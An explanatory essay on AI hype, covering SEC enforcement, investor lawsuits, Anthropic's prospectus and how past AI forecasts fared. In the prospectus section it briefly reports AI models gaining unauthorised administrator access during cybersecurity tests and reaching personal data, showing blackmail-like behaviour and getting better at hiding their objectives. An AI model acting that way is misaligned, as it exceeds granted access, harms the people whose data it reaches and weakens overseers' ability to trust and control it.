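GenesisAI, which planned an online marketplace for AI products, sold shares directly to the public under rules that exempt small companies from full registration. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that between 2019 and 2024 the company and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, raised more than $5.3 million from more than 4,000 investors, an average of about $1,300 each. They projected revenue of as much as $250 million by 2024, valued the company at more than $200 million, and claimed up to 25 partnerships and a waitlist of potential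 customers.

According to the SEC, the marketplace was in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. Cheishvili had estimated the valuations himself, the partnerships were not enforceable, and the waitlist did not exist. The SEC accused the defendants only of carelessness. They settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations, and Cheishvili agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2% of what the company raised, subject to court approval.

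### Lawsuits by investors

Investors have also brought more AI cases. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks US securities class actions, counted 7 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. AI cases made up about one in fifteen of all such suits in 2024.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often companies exaggerate, though. Lawyers usually sue after a share price has fallen, because investors need a loss to claim damages. The count therefore tends to miss exaggerations that weren't followed by a fall in the price, and it can include companies that described their prospects fairly but then had a bad quarter.

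Many of these suits fail because investors do not show that the defendants intended to deceive them. A New York judge dismissed a suit accusing UiPath, which makes automation software, of falsely promoting the success of a new strategy. The judge found that the investors had not shown that the defendants intentionally inflated the share price, according to Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good*. Another New York judge dismissed fraud claims against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, for similar reasons in an earlier case, in January 2025. But he let investors proceed with a claim that the company's first prospectus had misdescribed its use of AI, because Section 11 did not require them to prove intent.

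### Why an overdrawn trend is hard to punish

All of these enforcement cases depend on a claim that was false when the speaker made it. Nate's AI was not placing the orders, and GenesisAI had no waitlist. The GenesisAI case comes closest to being about a forecast, because the SEC objected that the company's revenue projections lacked "any reasonable basis", which is nearly the definition of hype. But the SEC could show this from facts at the time, above all that the product was still in testing.

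A company that exaggerates a real trend is much harder to accuse of making false claims. Sam Altman went well beyond the measurements when he wrote of predictable gains from "arbitrary amounts of money", but OpenAI could cite years of scaling experiments in his defence. A court would have to decide how far beyond the data a reasonable person may extrapolate, and researchers disagree about that. So a founder with no technology runs a greater legal risk than one who promises ten times what a good technology will deliver, although the second could cost investors far more.

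Some of the false claims described earlier would probably escape liability too. Kevin Weil's post that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems misstated a present fact, but he deleted it quickly, and an investor would struggle to show a loss from it. Meta labelled its best-scoring version of Llama 4 "experimental", which its lawyers could cite in its defence. Sequoia wasn't selling its own shares to the public when it predicted agents that could do a century's work.

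Regulators also skew the record of cases by choosing which ones to pursue. They have limited staff and prefer cases they can prove, and most defendants settle. None of the AI companies in Quinn Emanuel's survey builds leading models. The absence of a case against a company that does build them doesn't show that its claims were sound or that a court would excuse them.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. About 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, the things that could hurt shareholders, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

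The length is weak evidence of unusual danger. Mills's comparison also lists 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that few people consider a threat to humanity. Prospectuses are conventionally cautious because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit and including one has almost no downside.

Companies' disclosures of past incidents are more informative than their warnings about possible ones. Federal appeals courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred, so lawyers have good reason to disclose incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence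 that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail.

Outside the prospectus, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have been much more specific about the future. CNN (2025) reported Amodei's forecast about office jobs. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and Ortutay recounts a warning Amodei made in September.

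| Subject | Outside the prospectus | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Leading companies could be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" (2023 pitch) | Without enough compute, "we may be unable to train models that remain competitive" |
| Office work | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, maybe within a couple of years | AI could make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive" |
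| Speed | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Models could improve too fast for the company to put adequate safeguards in place |
| Danger | A 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

In these passages, Anthropic kept the substance of its claims about speed and danger but dropped the number or the date. It moved from confidence to doubt about competition, as almost any company would in a list of risks.

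The missing numbers are better evidence of how little measurement supports them than of what executives think, and Amodei may still believe his own figures. A careful lawyer would probably strike out a 10–25% chance of human extinction even if every manager agreed with it, because nobody could show the calculation behind it.

Legal liability does little to restrain claims that are both grand and vague. *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that describes the draft prospectus as a bet that AI will transform the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet. In a letter to shareholders, the founders write that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself". No investor could prove either statement false in court. The $40 trillion market figure is legally safe because Anthropic defined the market as wages, which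 total roughly that much.

Legal liability makes companies' accounts far more reliable than their slogans, and in this case the accounts also showed that a sceptic had been overconfident. Gruber wrote in September that anyone who believed Anthropic was profitable was "as crazy as they are", and that the company would not claim to be profitable in writing. Anthropic claimed a profit for the second quarter in its amended filing of 2 November, although Gruber could fairly cite the third-quarter loss against any claim of lasting profit.

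The same amendment added language on AI speeding up AI research. Rijo quotes Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The wording became firmer twice in a fortnight, which suggests that the duty to keep a prospectus current can force a company to disclose information sooner than it otherwise might. METR's assessment, published between the two statements, may also have contributed.

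### Warnings as advertising

Many critics think the warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch. Saying that a product may be too powerful to control implies that it is extremely powerful, and listeners may accept this without asking for evidence because the warning seems to be against the speaker's interest. CNN compared Amodei to the head of a soda company who announces that soda-making has become good enough to ruin the economy. People would doubt the soda maker's honesty or sanity, but they tend to listen when a technology executive talks this way.

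The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. He argues that a company that truly feared its product would stop making it, and complains that Anthropic lists the grim futures its products might bring about and then goes back to building those products. He also cites OpenAI's Altman, who has compared the company's work to the development of the atomic bomb and posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*, around the launch of GPT-5.

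Some investors openly say that fear is good for business, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). They reason that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments must buy AI to defend themselves. One of them said of the attention to Anthropic's warnings, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". A roadshow is the tour on which managers present a share sale to investors.

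The timing of AI companies' warnings can also look suspicious. In May 2026, The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Anthropic keeps issuing warnings and then raising tens of billions of dollars. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown days after filing its draft prospectus in June. US rules limit how a company can promote itself to investors while a share sale is pending. Anthropic announced the draft briefly and stated that the announcement was "not an offer to sell securities". A public warning about the technology still let the company talk about how capable AI had become.

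Securities law adds to the critics' case. An admission against one's own interest is usually believable because it hurts whoever makes it, but a warning in a prospectus lowers the company's risk of being sued. Anthropic can warn investors that its models may improve faster than anyone can make them safe, which protects it legally and also advertises rapid improvement.

Roger McNamee, a former investor in Google and Facebook, argues in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* (McNamee, 2026) that rogue technology is not going to kill us, and that the real harms are errors, young people losing skills and, above all, a threat to global financial stability. If he is right, talk of extinction draws investors into a bubble and distracts regulators from it.

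McNamee's financial warning deserves attention whether or not he is right about extinction, since a company can be dangerously overvalued and also make a dangerous product. But his flat assurance about rogue AI is also a forecast, and nobody has the evidence to be certain of it. The argument he dismisses starts from the observation that models sometimes do things their developers did not authorise. The unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed supports that observation, though it does not show that AI will kill anyone.

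Accusing a company of using a warning as marketing also doesn't show that the warning is false. Fires are dangerous even though smoke-alarm companies profit from the fear of them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the narrower point that such warnings can double as advertising.

### What the warnings cost

Companies issue some warnings that can hurt them, which suggests that the warnings are not purely advertising. Axios quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky as reporting that some investors fear a backlash in which the White House takes a stake in Anthropic and dilutes their shares. AI companies also worry that the public already dislikes AI and despises data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Companies that need permission to build dozens of data centres have little to gain from frightening people who live near the sites.

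Critics reply that regulation can benefit a rich company, because it can afford inspections that would ruin a small rival. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei has vehemently denied wanting to control the industry. His denial proves little, but the critics' objection applies only to rules that burden every company, not to penalties aimed at one.

Anthropic has faced such a penalty. Nolan reports that it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Losing a government customer is expensive, so by the logic of costly signals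 the refusal is better evidence of sincerity than any essay. However, it is evidence about the company's views on surveillance and weapons, and not directly about its views on extinction.

Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that", according to *VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (2026). The delay is documented, but we have only his word for the motive, and nobody knows how well an early Claude would have sold.

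Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of AI very seriously, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as ordinary engineering, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. This is harder for critics to explain, because if talk of catastrophe sold shares, Anthropic should have used plenty of it in the prospectus.

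Mills called the same pages the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. The two judgments are compatible, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies going public, while Mowshowitz was comparing the pages with what he and Anthropic's own executives say elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison matters more for the marketing charge, because it looks at what the same company tells different audiences. But lawyers tone down every prospectus, so this one would differ somewhat from the executives' other statements whatever Anthropic believed.

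Employees express similar fears when they have nothing to sell. In September a safety researcher at Anthropic resigned in a Slack note that warned of human extinction. The note went viral. Duprey (2026) reported in *Chamath Palihapitiya* that Palihapitiya, a technology investor, thought the disclosure question it raised could sink Anthropic's share sale. The sale instead set a record. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged concern about catastrophic risk "within our organization".

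Fear inside an AI company is good evidence against a cynical plot, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Anthropic's founders started the company largely because they worried about AI, and it has attracted employees who share that worry. Some executives also held their views before they had products to sell. Altman wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

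Newport has moved towards this view. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames the companies' conduct on "ideological commitments to superintelligence" rather than on salesmanship. People who sincerely believe that their product might end the world, and build it anyway, worry him more than people who only pretend to believe it.

Warnings about extinction can be hype even when they are sincere. A founder who believes there is a 25% chance of extinction is still going beyond the evidence if nothing supports that number over 2% or 60%. By contrast, researchers can test Anthropic's statement that its models have become better at hiding their objectives.

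### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would come from private records. The marketing explanation would be right if executives told their boards that the risk was negligible while warning the public of catastrophe, and wrong, at least about motive, if their internal estimates matched or exceeded the public ones. Outsiders seldom see such records, but lawsuits force companies to hand them over.

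Critics who rely on the timing of companies' warnings need to compare it with chance. AI companies announce things so often that almost any warning will come close to a launch, a filing or a funding round. If a company makes a major announcement every 30 days, a warning published on a random day will fall within a week of one almost half the time (14 days out of 30). To show a pattern, someone would have to list all of a company's warnings, including the forgotten ones, and find that they fall near share sales more often than they would by chance.

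Another test is whether a company's warnings change with its audience. If it uses fear to sell, we should expect it to warn customers and investors at least as strongly as it warns legislators. If it is worried but needs money, we should expect it to soften the message for investors, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did. Recordings of private investor meetings would be a fairer comparison than a prospectus, because lawyers have less control over what managers say in meetings.

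Choices that cost a company money would reveal more than any statement it makes. A company could delay a profitable model because it failed a safety test, publish the test, and accept the lost revenue while a rival went ahead. Repeated delays like this would be hard to explain as advertising. If companies always launched on schedule after issuing warnings, the critics' case would be stronger.

Now that Anthropic is listed, economists can also measure its shares' abnormal return after each new warning from the company and compare it with the return after a warning from a university scientist. If the shares reliably rose after Anthropic's warnings, the warnings would be benefiting its shareholders, but that alone would not prove that Anthropic issues them for the money.

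## How past and recent forecasts turned out

People have made public forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and many of those forecasts have passed their deadlines. A failed forecast was not necessarily hype, but past results are the only direct way to find out whose forecasts to adjust, in which direction, and by how much.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires the forecaster's exact words, the date, the deadline and the outcome. If the forecast missed, the score should also show whether the timing or the substance was wrong. A miss should count as a timing error only if the predicted event has since happened. Otherwise, anyone whose prediction failed could say it was merely early. Investors can lose heavily even when only the timing is wrong. If they could earn 10% a year elsewhere, a payment that arrives 30 years late is worth about 6% of what it would have been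 worth on time.

Small changes in wording can change whether a forecast is judged correct. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) turned this into a statement that AI will be writing all code "this time next year". Anyone scoring the caption would mark Amodei down for a more certain forecast than the one he made.

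Selective quotation can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. At the same event, Amodei recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both things happened, but a remembered forecast can't be scored like one recorded and dated at the time, and people remember their successes more easily. If an executive makes 50 bold forecasts, each with a 10% chance of coming true, about five will succeed. An admirer can make the executive look prescient by quoting only those five, and a critic can do the opposite by quoting only from the other 45.

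If forecasters give probabilities, the best way to compare them is by how much probability each gave to what happened. Statisticians measure the difference in bits, and each bit is a factor of two. If one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, another gives it 40%, and it rains, the first scores one bit better.

### Earlier booms

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Most of these predictions had no deadline, but the Navy expected to need about a year and $100,000 to finish a version that could read and write.

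This promise was based on a small but real result in which a computer learned, after about fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. After each mistake, the weights shift towards the right answer. Mathematicians proved that this procedure finds weights that work whenever such weights exist. No such weights exist for some simple questions, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on.

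Rosenblatt's machine, which he demonstrated in 1960, could recognise simple letters but could not read or write. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the perceptron's limits in 1969, and American funding for this kind of research had largely ended by the early 1970s. Today's language models, which are built from many layers of similar units, can talk, read and write, though they arrived decades after the Navy's deadline. Funders who took the missed deadline as evidence that the method would never work were also wrong.

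Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's program Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In November 1957, Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years in a speech he wrote with Newell.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
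| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, and AI proved far more famous ones in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having real aesthetic value | Computers have written music that listeners admire, but critics still disagree |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | This did not happen, although computer models of the mind became common |

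The first two forecasts were about 30 years too early, and the last was wrong in substance. Missing the 1967 deadline did little immediate harm to funding. The US defence research agency funded AI laboratories generously through the 1960s and cut back in the 1970s, partly because Congress wanted defence research to have clearer military uses.

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's main science funder and found that the field's results had fallen far short of its promises. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means examining 35^8 positions, or more than two trillion. After his report, the funder withdrew support from most British AI research.

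Lighthill was right that AI researchers had promised too much and that the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must examine, was a serious obstacle. He also expected work on general-purpose intelligent machines to fade away, leaving industrial automation and the study of the brain as separate fields. That forecast seemed reasonable for a long time, but researchers later found ways around the explosion, using faster computers and programs that learn which moves are worth examining.

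AI boomed again in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best known, XCON, checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars. Promoters took such successes as evidence that expert systems could supply expertise in every office, and sales of AI products grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. But large sets of rules were expensive to maintain and failed on unforeseen cases. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987, when cheaper machines matched their performance.

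Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982. It planned to build computers within ten years that could reason logically, hold conversations and translate. The project spent about $400 million and produced machines with hundreds of processors that were fast at logical deduction, but few people wanted them. Fear of falling behind Japan also led the United States and Britain to fund large computing programmes, both started in 1983.

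If the Fifth Generation forecast was about abilities, its planners were wrong about the timing, since computers now hold conversations and translate well. The planners expected to produce these abilities with explicit logic, but today's models learned them from text. An investor who believed in the planners' goal and waited would still have lost money by backing their method.

### Forecasts by Musk and Amodei

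In March 2024, Elon Musk posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". A few weeks later, he said this would happen around the end of 2025. His company xAI raised $6 billion that May, so the forecast was promotional.

Musk's forecast can't be scored precisely because "smarter" is vague. Most people would take it to mean outperforming the best person at any intellectual task, and in that sense the forecast was wrong. The best models of December 2025 could solve olympiad mathematics but could not do many ordinary office jobs reliably. Newer models still have gaps a year later, as Epoch AI found when it tried them on its own staff's work. The forecast was arguably true when he made it if "smarter" only means knowing more facts than any one person. It is too early to tell whether Musk was wrong only about the date.

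He has also pushed back his date. In 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, or by 2025. In January 2026 he said it might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest.

Amodei's forecast about code is easier to check. Its six-month period ended on 10 September 2025, although he hadn't said whose code he meant. For the industry as a whole, the forecast clearly failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* called it nowhere near reality, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave it an F when The Information asked for a grade. Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% in most other businesses in January 2026, four months after the deadline.

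Amodei later said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Pressed on whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research checked this in autumn 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public statements and private conversations. It concluded that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code, and around 90% on only a minority of teams. Counting every throwaway script would bring the share closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood the claim that way.

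Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged across the company in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder raised the figure to over 90% in its headline, but gave 80% in the article. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic still hadn't reported reaching 90%, although it was probably close. If the forecast was only about Anthropic, Amodei was right that AI's share of the code would grow, but it grew more slowly than he predicted.

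Still, the forecast was hype, judging by the public evidence in March 2025. Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code until that February, and no published trend implied a rise to 90% in six months. Amodei may have had private test results that supported the forecast, but he didn't cite any.

A critic who bet against Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months would have done only slightly better than he did. Redwood interprets the forecast as a 65% chance, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. Someone who gave it a 30% chance would have put 70% on the actual outcome and scored one bit better. Redwood guesses that its own forecast would have won by a little more. John Gruber, who later doubted in print that Anthropic was profitable, had marked his calendar to laugh at Amodei's forecast a year on. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder*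 (2026), he concedes that AI may well be writing 90% of new lines of code everywhere. His estimate is a guess and conflicts with Fortune's figures.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its value. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, people still wrote about 1.6 times as much code a day as they merged in total in 2024. AI apparently added a lot of code without replacing what people wrote, and some of the extra code may be worth little. Redwood guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

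Amodei has since made a bigger forecast. In January 2026 he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to another Fortune (2026) article. The twelve months end in January 2027. The article also quotes one engineer at Anthropic and one at OpenAI who no longer write code by hand, but most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person's help in October.

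Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", according to Patel's transcript. He added that he might not have predicted the particular direction of code. That margin is small for a ten-year forecast, but it is two to four times the length of a six-month forecast.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

Companies usually describe revenue more precisely, but outsiders can still misread the numbers. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* that OpenAI had admitted to a "massive financial failure" and that investors saw the gap as a sign of much weaker demand.

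The two figures differed mostly in what they counted. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, so OpenAI had not missed a target by $20 billion in October.

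It is less clear who produced the $70 billion figure. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Financial Times attributed it to investors, and that a source told The Information it came from one investor's estimate. But a Reuters source in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* described the lower figure as a drop from what OpenAI had signalled earlier.

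The Information's source said the estimate followed a remark by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, that the annualised figure had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Earlier reports had put the figure above $40 billion in mid-August. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, but Friar's 70% was measured from the end of June. A September figure of $50 billion implies a June figure of only about $29 billion. Applying the 70% to the August figure by mistake might explain the estimate, though no report confirms it.

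That same week, OpenAI told investors in its funding round that its annualised revenue would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, Dina reports. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the figure was still $50 billion at the end of November, when OpenAI had expected it to be nearly 20% higher. To reach $70 billion, revenue would have to grow 40% in December after two months of almost no growth. Wilkins was wrong about what happened in October, but by December his doubts about demand looked more justified.

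The Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), attributes the slowdown mostly to the weak debut of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model in mid-November, so its debut can't explain a flat October. Deutscher describes slowing demand from businesses and consumers, while OpenAI says the broader trend is still strong.

It would be unfair to judge OpenAI's forecasts only by 2026, because its 2025 revenue beat an earlier projection. In documents that newspapers reported on in September 2024, OpenAI projected $11.6 billion for 2025, and it took in about $13 billion. But its forecast of how much cash it would burn in 2026 was far too low.

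### The sceptics' record

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, the method behind all the leading models. The title has no deadline or measure, so he could defend it for a long time. But if it meant deep learning was about to stop improving, it was wrong almost at once. OpenAI released a much better image generator within weeks, ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March.

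Some of the essay's arguments have held up better than the claim in its title. Marcus doubted that lower prediction error alone would make models reliable, and chatbots still invent facts. He also wanted developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Companies have since connected models to calculators, code and proof checkers, which partly supports him. But the largest recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which trains the same kind of network that he thought was nearing its limits.

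A few months later, Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would still fail at least three of five tasks in 2029. The tasks included converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI will probably succeed at the proofs well before the deadline, since it already writes long proofs for computers to check, but it is unclear whether it will succeed at the cooking. Even if Marcus loses, the bet deserves more credit than the 2022 essay because he said in advance what would prove him wrong.

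In November 2024 several news organisations reported that scaling had begun to stall. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than expected, and Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Altman replied, "there is no wall".

OpenAI's loss figures later supported the reports about pretraining, but readers who concluded that AI itself had stalled were wrong. Within weeks, in December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher than earlier models on hard mathematics and programming. Altman was right that models' abilities were still improving, but his short answer avoided a question about pretraining that he was well placed to answer.

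### Forecasters with less to sell

Forecasts from people with less at stake than chief executives or professional critics are useful here. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked two groups how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it an average chance of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

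The specialists beat the superforecasters by almost two bits, and a forecast of 50% would have beaten the superforecasters by more than four. The superforecasters had nothing to sell, yet their error on that question was far larger than Amodei's about code, and in the opposite direction. Although this was a single question, it shows that independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Doubting dramatic claims works well in most fields but can fail badly in one that is changing fast.

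The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

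These forecasts differ by about twenty years, partly because they describe different events. The institute's question requires AI to succeed in every occupation, so a single difficult one could delay that event for years. Its panels also answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That speedup may shrink if the remaining work depends on slow experiments or scarce chips.

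The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecast sharply. Before November, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasters should revise when the evidence changes, but a date that moves this much in one update could move again. The group doesn't sell AI, but it depends on readers and donors who take its warnings seriously, so it still has some interest in persuading people, though less than companies that sell AI.

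The group's forecast will soon be easy to score, unless companies or governments slow AI down. Proposals to do that are already circulating, and people may disagree in 2028 about whether a slowdown was "substantial". The forecast would be easier to judge if the group said now how large a slowdown would count as substantial.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI exceeding expectations. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November using internal Claude models.

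Problems on this list were solved at 16 times the previous record pace, but that can't continue for long because only 68 remain. AI companies also target famous problems for the publicity, so progress on obscure ones may be slower.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Without this number, readers couldn't tell whether the model solves most hard problems or one in a thousand.

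In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. It had tried about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried, at very roughly $100 to $1,000 each.

Although the success rate was low, the achievement was enormous because mathematicians had failed to solve any of these problems. The October release included 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of 500 leading open problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, and 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof that the program Lean had checked line by line.

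Mathematicians' reactions are good evidence of what they had expected. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's model had used a technique from his own papers to solve two problems he thought could hardly be further apart.

The results also change how some older forecasts look. Simon and Newell's prediction of an important new theorem has indisputably come true, about 59 years late. In March 2025 Amodei gave a 70% or 80% chance that within two to four years, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. In mathematics, AI reached something like the Nobel Prize standard in less than two years. The rest of the forecast isn't due until 2027 at the earliest,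 and solving a famous mathematical problem doesn't show that a model can do other jobs, such as accounting.

Models had already been improving fastest on tasks where a computer could check their answers, and that trend was a better guide to 2026 than OpenAI's embarrassment over the Erdős problems. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on whether anyone buys it.

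### Adoption and profit

The scientist Scott Aaronson called the October results historic but knew of no direct practical use for any of them. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he expects some practical uses to come once people understand the new ideas. Forecasts about the economy have gone differently from forecasts about what models can do, mainly because people take time to put a new ability to use.

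About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as in its previous survey.

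The McKinsey figure counts companies, so it would stay flat if those already benefiting gained ten times as much. Managers may also struggle to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed in a year. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with some of what AI companies promised. In January 2025 Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Agents did join some workforces, especially in software, but a material change for companies in general should have raised the figure above 37%.

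A large improvement in one task can have a much smaller effect on the whole job. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest in meetings, planning and checking. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, it takes 8% of the old week instead of 40%. The whole job now takes 68% as long, so the programmer gets about 1.5 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the programmer would get only about 1.7 times as much done.

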